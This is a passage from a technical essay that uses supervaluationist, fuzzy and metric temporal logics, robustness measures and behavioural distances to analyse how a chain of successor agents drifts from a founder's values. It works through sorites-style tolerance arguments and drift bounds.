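| a_5 | 0.10 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| a_6 | 0.12 | No | No | No | No | No |

"a_1 is close to the founder" is therefore supertrue, and the same claim about a_6 or any later agent is superfalse. For a_2 to a_5, the claim is neither supertrue nor superfalse. But every agent is 0.02 from its predecessor, which counts as close on all five thresholds, so "every agent is close to its predecessor" is supertrue.

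Here "acceptable" means "close enough to the founder". At each threshold, the founder is acceptable and a_20 is not, so some acceptable agent has an unacceptable successor. The tolerance principle is therefore false at all five thresholds, which makes it false under supervaluationism. But no single application of it is false at all five. For example, "If a_3 is acceptable, so is a_4" fails only at the 0.07 threshold.

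The sorites argument is still valid on this view. Fine shows that supervaluationism preserves classical logic for a language without a word for "definitely", so the problem must be in a premise.

### Truths that link borderline cases

Fine's case against the alternatives starts with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing is both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is borderline. Each conjunction joins two borderline sentences, so a rule based only on whether the parts are true, false or borderline can't give the correct result for both.

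He calls these links between borderline sentences *penumbral connections*. Some involve different cases of one word (if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs), and others involve different words, such as "pink" and "red". Supervaluationism preserves both kinds because each sharpening makes the whole vocabulary precise at once. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, count this among the view's main attractions.

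The chain has penumbral connections as well. Agent a_11 gives the protected interest less weight than a_10 does, so "a_11 is acceptable and a_10 is not" should be plainly false, and it is false at every threshold. With the fuzzy degrees used earlier, a_10 is acceptable to degree 0.50 and a_11 to degree 0.45. If "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "and" takes the minimum, the sentence is true to degree 0.45.

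A degree theorist can reply with the stronger "and" of Łukasiewicz logic, which gives degree 0 to the absurd sentence and to any sentence joined to its own negation. But if the blob is pink, red and small to degree 0.5 each, the stronger "and" gives degree 0 not only to "pink and red" but also to "pink and small" and even "pink and pink". One could use the strong "and" for pairs that exclude each other and the weak one elsewhere, but the speaker would already have to know the penumbral connections.

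Another reply is to stop computing the degree of a compound from the degrees of its parts. Dorothy Edgington's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, does this while keeping classical logic. Igor Douven and Lieven Decock have since proposed that her degrees have the structure of probabilities. Two events can each have probability 0.5 while the probability of both is anything from 0 to 0.5, so "pink and red" and "pink and small" can differ in degree. This answers the objection about the blob, but it gives up the truth tables that made fuzzy logic easy to calculate with.

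### Thresholds or partitions

A threshold is a natural way to make a word that applies by degrees precise. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a computer formalisation of the theory, uses thresholds for gradable adjectives. But closeness between agents can also be made precise in another way, which changes which premise of the sorites fails.

If each sharpening defines closeness by a threshold, it is supertrue (true on every sharpening) that closeness is not transitive. If a_k is the last agent close to the founder on a given sharpening, then the founder is close to a_k and a_k is close to its successor, but the founder is not close to that successor.

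No single trio of agents shows this on all five thresholds. To count as close under the strictest threshold, the trio's two links can be at most 0.03 each, so the outer two agents are at most 0.06 apart, which is still close under the most lenient threshold.

The alternative is to let each sharpening divide the agents into cells and count two agents as close when they share a cell. Sharing a cell is transitive, so transitivity is supertrue. Take five such partitions, in which the founder's cell ends at a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4 and a_5 respectively. They give the same verdicts as the table on who is close to the founder, but different verdicts on single steps. In the first partition, a_1 and a_2 lie in different cells, so they are not close, although their weights differ by only 0.02.

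If the founder and the last agent fall in different cells on every partition, it is supertrue that some step crosses a boundary. If no step did, both agents would be in the same cell by transitivity.

| | Each sharpening is a threshold | Each sharpening is a partition |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness is transitive | Superfalse | Supertrue |
| Every step is close | Supertrue | Superfalse |
| Tolerance principle | Superfalse | Supertrue |

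The tolerance principle holds on partitions because an agent that shares a cell with an acceptable agent also shares the founder's cell. The argument then fails because not every step is close.

Partitions suit a phrase like "has the same values", or a scheme that sorts agents into fixed grades, but not "close enough" in the running example, where everyone agrees that a difference of 0.02 is tolerable. A sharpening that separates a_1 from a_2 would contradict that agreement, so the rest of this section uses thresholds.

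### A last close generation that is no generation in particular

For every threshold, some generation is the last one close to the founder, so "some generation is the last close one" is supertrue. But that generation can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 depending on the threshold, so "generation n is the last close one" is not supertrue for any n.

Many people find it hard to accept that there can be a last close generation when it isn't true of any particular generation that it is the last close one. The claim also sounds like the sharp boundary that supervaluationism was supposed to avoid. Epistemicists accept such a boundary and say that nobody can know where it is, but supervaluationists want to deny that there is one.

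The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives supervaluationists' usual reply. They accept "It is true that some generation is the last close one" but reject "There is some generation of which it is true that it is the last close one." Only the second claim would make "close enough" precise.

Fine gives two reasons why the correct claim sounds wrong. First, any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, but that has nothing to do with vagueness, since it is just as arbitrary which straw breaks a camel's back. Second, the generation that makes the claim true changes from one sharpening to the next. He compares this shift to ambiguity. If John went to the river bank to fish, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a financial one, although neither half is true on both readings.

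The reply is consistent, but it means giving up the expectation that a true "some" claim has a true instance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosanna Keefe, whose 2000 book defends supervaluationism, grants that these results are counterintuitive but argues that the theory as a whole still does better than its rivals. The encyclopedia calls this defence "risky" because it depends on her being right about how the theory compares with every rival.

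A founder also faces a practical problem, because nobody can follow the instruction "stop at the last close generation" just by knowing what "close enough" means. People can follow "stop at generation 1", which keeps to agents that everybody counts as close, or "stop by generation 5", which excludes only agents that nobody counts as close.

### Sharpenings as whole histories

*Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic* (Gigante, Gómez Álvarez and Lyon, 2023) combines sharpenings with the temporal operators X ("next"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). In this logic, a sharpening is a history, an endless sequence of states, and a standpoint s is a non-empty set of histories. The formula □_s φ means "according to s, it is unequivocal that φ", and is true at a moment if φ is true at that moment in every history in s. The formula ◇_s φ means "according to s, it is conceivable that φ", and is true at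 a moment if φ is true at that moment in at least one history in s.

Their example is about medical devices. Germany counts a device as safe only if it has passed testing, while Italy also accepts a device that is comparable to a tested one. From the standpoint that covers both countries, it is conceivable but not unequivocal that a device is safe without having passed testing.

Each of the five thresholds gives one history of the successor chain, which records at every generation whether the current agent is close to the founder. The histories have no end, so we repeat a_20 forever. From the standpoint that contains all five histories, departure from the founder's values is conceivable from generation 2 and unequivocal from generation 6.

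Smaller groups of reviewers can have their own standpoints. Departure is unequivocal from generation 3 for a strict group that allows only 0.03 and 0.05, but it becomes conceivable only at generation 4 for a lenient group that allows 0.07, 0.09 and 0.10.

With the subscript left out for the standpoint that contains every history, two formulas look alike but differ in meaning:

- □F¬close: on every sharpening, the lineage is eventually not close to the founder.
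- F□¬close: eventually there is a generation that is not close to the founder on any sharpening.

F□¬close implies □F¬close, because if one generation is too far away on every sharpening, then each sharpening has a generation that is too far away. In the running example, a_6 makes both formulas true. They could hardly differ there, since an agent too far away for the most lenient threshold is too far away for all the others.

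A lineage can depart from its founder's values at some point on every sharpening without any one generation departing on all of them. This can happen when the sharpenings disagree about which values matter. Suppose one sharpening measures only honesty and another only kindness, and a lineage loses its honesty, recovers it, and then loses its kindness. It departs on each sharpening at some point, but no generation departs on both. The same can happen with a single value in an endless lineage. Suppose the value's distance from the founder rises towards 0.10, getting as close as we like without reaching it, and the admissible thresholds are all those from 0.03 up to but not including 0.10. The distance eventually passes each threshold, but no single agent is far enough from the founder to pass them all.

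The missing instance has the same structure. □F(close ∧ X¬close) is true because every sharpening has a last close generation, but no single generation is the last close one on all sharpenings, so F□(close ∧ X¬close) is false.

Gigante and colleagues claimed that deciding whether a formula in their logic is satisfiable (true in at least one model) is PSPACE-complete, which would make it no harder than in ordinary temporal logic. Demri and Wałęga (2024) contradict this in *Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL*, proving that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case an algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. To show where the difficulty comes from, they construct a fairly short formula whose models all contain infinitely many histories, with exponentially many different states among them at every late enough moment.

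Demri and Wałęga also find a fragment that really is PSPACE-complete, which allows no temporal operator inside a standpoint operator. It includes F□¬close but not □F¬close. These complexity results apply to deciding whether any lineage could meet a set of requirements. They don't make the running example hard to check, since its five histories are already known.

### When the lineage departs, and how far it goes

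A limit on step size bounds how early the lineage can depart. If no step is larger than δ, then a_n is at most nδ from the founder, so on a sharpening with threshold ε, the lineage can't depart while nδ is at most ε. With steps of 0.02 and a strictest threshold of 0.03, the lineage can't depart before generation 2 on any sharpening.

Steps of at most 0.0015 are enough to keep a_20 close to the founder under every threshold, while steps of up to 0.005 are enough under the most lenient one.

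These are the earliest possible dates. A latest date requires a further assumption, because a lineage that changes in small steps may stop drifting or drift back. If the weight falls by at least δ in every generation, departure is unequivocal by the first generation n for which nδ exceeds 0.10, which is generation 6 in the running example.

The formulas of standpoint temporal logic do not contain the distances used in the arithmetic. Each history records only whether an agent is close to the founder. Suppose a second chain follows the running example down to a_6 and then keeps the weight at 0.68 forever, whereas in the running example the weight goes on falling to 0.40. The two chains have the same five histories, so every formula about closeness to the founder has the same truth value for both.

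Adding a proposition for "the next agent is close to this one" doesn't help, because it is true throughout both chains. The founder can learn that departure happens between generations 2 and 6, but not how much worse things get afterwards.

### Giving the sharpenings weights

Some thresholds can count more than others. David Lewis, in *General Semantics* (1970), and Hans Kamp, in *Two Theories about Adjectives* (1975), suggested measuring the share of sharpenings that make a sentence true. This brings back degrees of truth without using truth tables to combine them. If the five thresholds have equal weight, "a_2 is close to the founder" is true to degree 4/5, and the same claim about a_3, a_4 and a_5 is true to degrees 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. "a_4 is close and a_3 is not" has degree 0, as the penumbral connection requires.

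If each of n claims holds on at least 1 − ε of the weight, then each fails on at most ε. Some claim fails on at most nε of the weight in total, so all n hold together on at least 1 − nε. This is the union bound from probability theory, and it has the same form as Łukasiewicz's bound for fuzzy premises.

The running example attains this bound. Each of the five conditionals "if this agent is close to the founder, so is the next", for a_1 to a_5, fails on exactly one threshold, so each holds on 4/5 of the weight. On each threshold one of them fails, so the weight on which all five hold is 0, which equals 1 − 5 × 1/5.

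The claims "a_1 is close to the founder" through "a_5 is close to the founder" combine differently. All five hold together on 1/5 of the weight, the same share as the least secure claim, because any threshold that admits a_5 admits the others. So the same weights can reproduce either Łukasiewicz's "and" or the minimum, depending on whether the claims fail on the same sharpenings.

Exactly one of the twenty conditionals in the chain fails on each threshold, so the shares of the weight on which they fail add up to 1, however the weights are chosen. At least one conditional therefore holds on no more than 0.95 of the weight. Łukasiewicz logic gave the same figure for the tolerance principle, which generalises over all the conditionals. Here the principle fails on every threshold, so it holds on none of the weight.

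Other results depend on weights that are hard to justify. Equal weights on five representative thresholds may look neutral, but spreading the weight evenly from 0.03 to 0.10 looks just as neutral. Under the even spread, the conditionals for a_1 to a_5 fail on 1/7, 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 0 of the weight. The conditional for a_5 now holds on the full weight but is not supertrue, because it fails at exactly 0.10.

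The union bound also doesn't limit drift when it is applied to claims about individual steps. "This step is close" holds on the full weight at every generation, so "every step is close" does too, even though the chain ends 0.40 from the founder. The weights measure disagreement about standards when the claims are about closeness to the founder, so they can't distinguish between agents once the standards agree, as with a_6 and a_20, which both have a share of 0.

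### When the range of thresholds is itself vague

The table of thresholds has two sharp edges, one between a_1 and a_2 and another between a_5 and a_6. It is unclear why the admissible thresholds should stop at exactly 0.03 and 0.10. If "close enough" is vague, "admissible threshold" seems to be vague too, which is known as *higher-order vagueness*. Supervaluationism may therefore replace one implausible boundary with two.

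Fine discusses the problem using an operator D, for "definitely". If there is just one fixed set of admissible sharpenings, D obeys the modal logic S5, so whatever is definitely true is definitely definitely true. That rules out borderline cases of borderline cases, but Fine thinks there are some. For example, James, who has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, might be a borderline case of a borderline case of baldness.

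His solution is to let the set of admissible sharpenings vary too, and then the set of those sets, and so on without end. Suppose one admissible set of thresholds goes up to 0.10 and another goes up to 0.12. Under the first set, a_6 is definitely not close to the founder, but this isn't definite under the second, because a threshold of 0.12 counts a_6 as close. Someone who uses the first set can therefore say that a_6 is definitely not close, but not that it is *definitely* definitely not close, so axiom 4 fails for "definitely", as it did for closeness.

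This removes the sharp edges but makes the departure dates less firm. Unequivocal departure comes at generation 6 on the first set and generation 7 on the second. The theory doesn't specify the strictest threshold to plan for, so a founder who wants a guarantee has to choose it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further difficulties raised by Timothy Williamson. One is that supertruth loses properties people expect truth to have once higher-order vagueness is allowed. Keefe has a rebuttal, and some philosophers avoid the problem by not identifying truth with supertruth. *Vague So Untrue* names Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin among them.

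The other difficulty is that some classical rules of inference fail once the language contains D. If "a_3 is close" is supertrue, so is "a_3 is definitely close". Classically, one could then infer the conditional "if a_3 is close, it is definitely close". But at a threshold of 0.07, a_3 is close and not definitely close, so the conditional is false there. Fine acknowledged this result in 1975. It matters to a reviewer who reasons from suppositions, because what follows from an established verdict may not follow from a supposed one.

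### Denying every cut-off

Fine later abandoned supervaluationism in a *Synthese* paper. He now objects to the feature that his earlier theory defended. A supervaluationist will neither assert nor deny that the cut-off comes after a_1, and likewise for a_2 to a_5. Fine calls this "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive". He thinks that if there is no sharp line, one should be able to deny that it falls at any given place.

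His new account is *global*, meaning that it treats vagueness as a feature of a range of cases rather than of a single case. Someone could answer yes or no to "is this agent acceptable?" for each of the twenty-one agents. "Acceptable" is indeterminate over the chain if every such complete set of answers is false. A single agent can't be indeterminate, because saying so would deny both that it is acceptable and that it is not, which is a contradiction. We therefore can't describe the chain as having gaps at a_2 to a_5.

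Holliday (2024), in *Vagueness and the Connectives*, works out which logics make it consistent to say that the first case is a yes, the last is a no, and there is no sharp cut-off between any two neighbours. This combination is inconsistent in both classical and intuitionistic logic. It is consistent in the logic of the global approach, which gives up the law that every sentence is either true or has a true negation ("p or not p"). It is also consistent in orthologic, first developed for quantum mechanics, which keeps that law but gives up distributivity, the inference from "p, and either q or r" to "either p and q, or p and r".

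In Holliday's construction, a state accepts every agent up to some point and rejects every agent from some later point on, with at least one agent undecided in between. For example, one state might accept agents up to a_3 and reject them from a_5, while another accepts them up to a_2 and rejects them from a_4. These states are compatible because neither accepts an agent that the other rejects. But they can't be merged, since the result would accept a_3 and reject a_4, and no state may contain a cut-off like that. These models therefore leave out the complete sharpenings on which supertruth depends.

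It is then consistent to hold that the founder is acceptable, that a_20 is not, and that no acceptable agent has an unacceptable successor. But the last claim no longer supports any inference from one agent to the next. Given that a_0 is acceptable, and that it is not the case that a_0 is acceptable and a_1 isn't, a reviewer cannot conclude in either logic that a_1 is acceptable. This blocks the sorites argument at its first step, where the conclusion would have been correct, as well as at its twentieth.

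## Metric temporal logic: closeness as a distance with a time limit

An engineer who had to approve successors would probably set a sharp limit on how far an agent may differ from the founder, rather than look for a logic that avoids one, and then work out how long the chain is certain to stay within it. "Every agent is close enough to the founder" becomes "for the next 20 generations, no agent's weight differs from the founder's by more than 0.10".

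So far one threshold, ε, has served for both comparisons. From here on, ε is the largest step allowed between neighbours and δ is the largest distance allowed from the founder. A founder might tolerate a distance of 0.10 but steps of only 0.02.

### Numbers on time and numbers on states

The word "metric" has two uses here, and in the name "metric temporal logic" it refers to time. The logic dates from 1990. Its time limits let one require a machine to respond within five seconds, not just eventually. Its formulas are still either true or false.

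The other metric is a distance between states. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, use such a distance to define a formula's *robustness*, which measures how far a system is from changing the formula's truth value.

The time limits go in brackets after the operator. G_[a,b]φ is true at generation t when φ is true at every generation from t + a to t + b, and F_[a,b]φ is true when φ is true at one or more of them. "Always within the next 20 steps" is therefore G_[0,20]. The two requirements on a chain become:

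- **Step formula:** G_[0,19](|Xw − w| ≤ ε)
- **Founder formula:** G_[0,20](|w − c| ≤ δ)

Time limits can also set a deadline for repairs. Fainekos and Pappas open with the requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. A founder could require G(w < 0.75 → F_[1,2](w ≥ 0.78)), which gives the lineage two generations to bring a weight that falls below 0.75 back to at least 0.78. The running example violates this requirement at a_3, whose weight is 0.74, because the next two agents have weights of 0.72 and 0.70.

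These limits are measured in generations, not months. Fainekos and Pappas point out that when time is a sequence of samples, a limit such as [1,3] refers to the number of samples. To express real time, they pair each sample with a time stamp. This matters to a founder who wants a two-year guarantee. Two years contain four steps if a new successor appears every six months, but twenty-four if one appears every month, and twenty-four steps of 0.02 could add up to 0.48.

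### How far a formula is from failing

Robustness follows from a few rules, which start with the simplest conditions and work outwards:

1. A simple condition on the current value gets the distance from that value to the edge of the permitted range. The number is positive inside the range and negative outside it. If the range is 0.70 to 0.90, a weight of 0.76 gets 0.06 and a weight of 0.64 gets −0.06.
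2. "Not" reverses the sign.
3. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" takes the larger.
4. "Always" takes the lowest number in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. (In an endless interval these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.)

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a soundness theorem that a formula is true when its robustness is positive and false when it is negative. When robustness is zero, the formula could be either true or false, because the value is zero at the edge of the permitted range whether or not the range includes that edge.

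If a formula has robustness r, then every sequence of values that stays less than |r| away from the original at every moment gives the formula the same truth value. Suppose a founder forecasts that the weight will fall by 0.003 each generation. The forecast puts a_20 at 0.74, so with δ = 0.10 the founder formula has robustness 0.04. Any lineage whose weights stay less than 0.04 from the forecast will also satisfy the formula, even if its steps vary in size.

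The rules sometimes understate this margin. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true margin is 2. But the rules compute a margin of 1 for each range and take the larger, which gives 1. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the rules never overstate the margin, and that they are exact for a true formula that uses only "and" and "always", such as the founder formula.

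A lineage can also have a margin in time. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes the spatial robustness described so far from time robustness, which is roughly how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. With δ = 0.10, the running example stays within the founder's tolerance up to a_5, so a requirement that covers only the first three generations has a margin of two generations.

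### The two formulas on the running example

Let the step limit be 0.03 and the tolerance for distance from the founder be 0.10.

| Up to generation | Weight | Robustness of step formula | Robustness of founder formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.30 |

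The step formula has the same robustness throughout, because every step is 0.01 below the limit and "always" takes the lowest value. Fuzzy "always" had the same defect when it took the minimum. The founder formula's robustness falls by 0.02 per generation, reaching zero at a_5 and turning negative at a_6. The formula is still true at a_5 because the tolerance includes a difference of exactly 0.10.

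Replacing the lowest value with a plain average does not detect accumulation. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* proposes a change of this kind, but when the steps are equal, their average margin is the same as the margin of each step, so the step formula still gets 0.01. Averaging also makes the founder formula worse, because the average margin from a_0 to a_9 is 0.01, which is positive although the last four of those agents are outside the tolerance.

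Measurement errors affect the formulas differently. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a formula's robustness is Lipschitz continuous (a change in the input changes the result at most in proportion) if the simple conditions in the formula are. If a reviewer's record of each weight is off by at most 0.01, the robustness of the founder formula is also off by at most 0.01. The step formula compares two weights, so its robustness could be off by 0.02, twice its margin in the table. The reviewer could therefore pass a step that was too large or refuse one that was within the limit.

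### The nε bound and the guaranteed horizon

Although the step formula doesn't register accumulation, it does limit it. A distance obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). If every step is at most ε, then

d(a_0, a_2) ≤ d(a_0, a_1) + d(a_1, a_2) ≤ 2ε,

d(a_0, a_3) ≤ d(a_0, a_2) + d(a_2, a_3) ≤ 3ε,

and in general d(a_0, a_n) ≤ nε. The running example attains this bound with ε = 0.02, while the chain that alternates between 0.80 and 0.78 stays far below it. (How fast the drift of a real chain grows depends on how its steps combine, which is a separate question.)

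Metric temporal logic can state the result as an implication between the two formulas. Whenever Nε ≤ δ,

G_[0,N−1](|Xw − w| ≤ ε) → G_[0,N](|w − c| ≤ δ).

Without the time limits, the implication is false for every positive ε, because a long enough chain of small steps will exceed any tolerance.

The largest N for which the implication is guaranteed is δ/ε rounded down, written ⌊δ/ε⌋. With δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, the largest N is 5, as it was with the Łukasiewicz bound.

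| Largest step ε | Guaranteed generations, δ = 0.03 | Guaranteed generations, δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 100 |

The lineage may still be close to its founder after the guarantee runs out. To find out, the founder needs more information than the size of the steps, such as a direct comparison of the new agent with the founder.

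### Allowances that shrink

The derivation still holds when the limit differs from one generation to the next. If the first step is at most ε_1, the second at most ε_2, and so on, the drift after n steps is at most the sum of the first n limits. An endless lineage can therefore stay within a fixed tolerance if this sum never exceeds that tolerance.

The simplest way to do this is to halve the limit at each step. The limits are then ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, and after n steps they add up to 2ε(1 − 1/2^n), which is less than 2ε. With a first limit of 0.02, every agent stays less than 0.04 from the founder. That meets the most lenient threshold, 0.10, but not the strictest, 0.03, which would need a first limit of at most 0.015.

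The limits are much smaller for later generations. The tenth step may be at most about 0.00004, and the twentieth about 0.00000004. An agent that could build a successor this accurately would come close to the perfect copying that the informal argument required. A reviewer would also have to measure values to eight decimal places to enforce the rule. The first successor gets half of the total allowance, even though later agents may know more about which changes are worth making.

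The step limits can shrink more slowly than by halving and still keep the total drift bounded. If the nth step is at most ε/n², the limits add up to less than 1.65ε however long the chain runs, or about 0.033 when ε is 0.02. The twentieth step can then be as large as 0.00005, over a thousand times the limit under halving. Limits of ε/n shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without bound. With ε = 0.02, it passes 0.10 at generation 83. Any schedule with a finite total must bring its limits down towards zero, so a lineage that has to keep making changes of some minimum size can't follow one.

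Writing such a schedule as a formula is awkward, because a finite formula can contain only finitely many thresholds. One alternative is to compare each step with the step before:

G(|XXw − Xw| ≤ ½|Xw − w|)

If the first step is at most ε, this keeps the drift below 2ε. But it is stricter than the schedule, because if one successor copies its predecessor exactly, no later agent may change anything.

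Fainekos and Pappas warn that metric temporal logic can't express what happens in the limit. If every step in the halving schedule lowers the weight by the full amount, the weight approaches 0.76 but never reaches it, so "eventually the weight is at most 0.76" is false, with a robustness of zero. The founder can use the logic to state a bound that always holds, but not to state the value the weight approaches.

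### Choosing the distance

The nε bound holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it gives no reason to prefer one such distance to another. But the choice of distance can change which agents count as close.

One option is to define the distance between two agents as the largest difference between their utility functions over all outcomes. This requires a common scale, because doubling all of an agent's utilities changes none of its choices but would change the distance. Suppose each agent scores an outcome as w times its value for the protected interest plus 1 − w times its value for everything else, with both values between 0 and 1. The largest difference between two utility functions is then the difference between their weights, which is the value distance used so far.

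We could also compare what the agents choose. Let option A protect the interest completely and achieve nothing else, and let option B do the reverse. An agent with weight w gets utility w from A and 1 − w from B, so it chooses A if w is above 0.50. Agents a_0 to a_14 choose A, a_15 is indifferent, and every agent from a_16 on chooses B.

| Agents | Value distance | Same choice? | Loss from the later agent's choice, by the earlier agent's standards |
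|---|---|---|---|
| a_0 and a_14 | 0.28 | Yes | 0 |
| a_14 and a_16 | 0.04 | No | 0.04 |
| a_0 and a_16 | 0.32 | No | 0.60 |

The founder and a_14 make the same choice even though their values are far apart. By a_16 the choice has reversed, although its values are still close to a_14's. A founder who watched only this choice would see no change for fourteen generations and then a reversal.

The last column shows what links the two measures. Let u be the founder's utility function and v the successor's, and suppose they differ by at most d on every outcome. If the successor picks B over A, then v(B) ≥ v(A), so

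u(B) ≥ v(B) − d ≥ v(A) − d ≥ u(A) − 2d.

By its own standards, the founder loses at most 2d from the successor's choice. In the running example, this bound is 0.20 after five generations and 0.80 after twenty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The argument works only if d is the largest difference over *all* outcomes. Two utility functions might differ by 0.01 on every ordinary outcome and by 0.50 on one strange outcome. Their average difference would be small, but a powerful optimiser that prefers the strange outcome may well bring it about. Demski and Garrabrant raised this amplification problem. Using the largest difference accounts for it, but finding that difference requires comparing the utility functions on outcomes that nobody has yet seen.

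A distance also need not be symmetric. Suppose d(x, y) measures how much less weight y gives the protected interest than x does, and is zero if y gives it more. The triangle inequality still holds, and so does the nε bound. A founder who wouldn't object to a successor that cared *more* about the interest could use this distance, although "close enough" would no longer be a symmetric relation.

### Distances between behaviours

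Agents make sequences of choices, and computer scientists have developed distances between whole patterns of behaviour. They model a system as a set of states, the moves between them, and what an observer sees in each state. Two systems are *bisimilar* if each can match every move of the other indefinitely, while an observer sees the same things in both.

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relax this requirement. Two systems are *approximately bisimilar* with precision p if each can keep matching the other's moves while their observed outputs stay within p of each other. The distance between the systems is the smallest such p (strictly, the greatest lower bound of all such p).

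Girard and Pappas found the same logical pattern as in the successor chain. Approximate bisimilarity is not transitive for a fixed precision above zero, but if the first system matches the second to within p and the second matches the third to within q, the first matches the third to within p + q. They call this a triangle inequality and use it to show that their distance is a pseudometric, which is like a metric except that two different systems can be at distance zero. They also note that being approximately bisimilar with *some* precision is an equivalence relation. This relation is transitive because it puts no limit on how large the precision may be.

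Their main application is to safety. If the distance between two systems is smaller than the gap between the first system's reachable observations and the unsafe ones, the second system is safe too. Suppose nothing the founder can do comes within 0.15 of an unsafe observation, and each successor matches its predecessor's behaviour to within 0.02. Then a_7 is within 0.14 of the founder and is therefore safe. At a_8 the bound is 0.16, which exceeds the 0.15 margin, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

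The 0.02 here must be a distance between behaviours. A founder can't derive it from the weights, because a tiny change in weight reversed the behaviour in the choice between A and B.

*Linear and Branching System Metrics* (de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga, 2009) distinguishes linear behavioural distances, which compare complete histories, from branching ones, which compare systems move by move. For example, suppose two agents each take office and then either protect an interest or sacrifice it. The first decides after taking office. The second can take office in two ways, one of which commits it to protecting the interest and the other to sacrificing it. Both agents have the same possible histories, so their linear distance is 0. But if the second takes office in the way that commits it to the sacrifice, only the first could still protect the interest. If protecting scores 1 and sacrificing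 scores 0, their bisimulation-based branching distance is 1.

*Distances for Weighted Transition Systems* (2011) shows that this problem is general. For all the ways of comparing histories described as interesting in the paper, the linear and branching distances are topologically inequivalent, so results about one usually don't carry over to the other. A founder who limits the linear distance at each step does not thereby limit the branching distance, even for a_1.

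For deterministic systems, the two kinds of distance agree under one definition of "deterministic" but can differ under a weaker one. Girard and Pappas prove that the distances are equal if each labelled action has at most one result and the system has a single starting state. De Alfaro and colleagues find that the distances can differ, but they call a system deterministic as long as its possible next states look different from one another. Their definition still allows a choice between two next states that look almost the same, and such states can lead to very different futures.

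Behavioural distances also limit how much other requirements can change. In an earlier report with the same title, de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga (2005) assign numerical values to temporal logic formulas, much as robustness does. They prove that the value of any such formula differs between two systems by at most the symmetric linear distance between them. If each successor's behaviour is within ε of its predecessor's in this sense, then after n generations the value of any requirement the logic can express has changed by at most nε, so the founder doesn't have to decide in advance which of those requirements will matter.

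### What discounting hides

A distance between two lineages has to combine their differences across all generations. One method is to take the largest difference, and Fahrenberg and Legay (2013) collect several others in *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems*. In one of their examples, the distance between two systems is 4 if only the largest difference counts, 3.24 if later differences count for less, and infinite if the differences are added up.

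Suppose two lineages drift from an ideal one whose weight stays at 0.80. The first follows the running example down to 0.40 and stays there. The second drops to 0.40 at generation 1, then returns to 0.80 at generation 2 and stays there. The discounted distance multiplies each lineage's difference from the ideal at generation n by 0.9^n, then takes the largest result.

| Distance from the ideal lineage | Permanent drift to 0.40 | One-generation lapse to 0.40 |
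|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Largest discounted difference | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Sum of differences | infinite | 0.40 |
| Long-run average difference | 0.40 | 0 |

The largest difference doesn't distinguish the two lineages. Discounting does, but it makes the brief lapse look five times as bad as the permanent loss. The discounted drift peaks at about 0.07 around generations 9 and 10, then shrinks because the discount reduces the difference faster than the drift increases it. With a tolerance of 0.10, the permanent loss would pass. So would a lineage that kept losing 0.02 per generation until its weight reached zero at a_40, where the discounted difference is 0.01.

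Discounting can make sense in other settings. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argue that for systems that run indefinitely, a possible bug in the distant future is "less troubling than a potential bug today". This is reasonable if someone will be around to fix the bug, or if the system may be obsolete by then. A founder who wants its values to last can't rely on either condition, since later agents inherit the loss and the people or agents who might have corrected it may have drifted too. The 2005 report by de Alfaro and colleagues describes discounted distances as measures of "local similarity". That description fits here, because the distances would measure how well the lineage behaves in the near future.

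### Does a sharp tolerance miss the point?

A philosopher of vagueness could object that this approach no longer addresses vagueness, because the engineer invents a sharp boundary, while fuzzy logic and supervaluationism were attempts to represent the lack of one.

The engineer can admit this. People set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour because drivers and police need a rule they can apply, even though the limit doesn't define "too fast" and nobody thinks that 30 is safe and 31 is dangerous. Similarly, choosing δ is a decision about what to permit, and a cautious founder can set it at 0.03, where everyone agrees that the agents are close.

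The engineer can also report how far a system is from the pass/fail threshold. Fahrenberg and Legay give the example of a level crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before a train arrives. In one design they close 58 seconds before, and in another 1 second before. Both designs fail, but they miss the requirement by 2 and 59 seconds, which shows which one is dangerous. In the successor chain, the verdict changes abruptly from pass to fail at a_6, while robustness falls gradually from 0 at a_5 to −0.02 at a_6 and −0.30 at a_20. Someone who prefers a different tolerance can recalculate the margin by subtracting the drift from the new δ.

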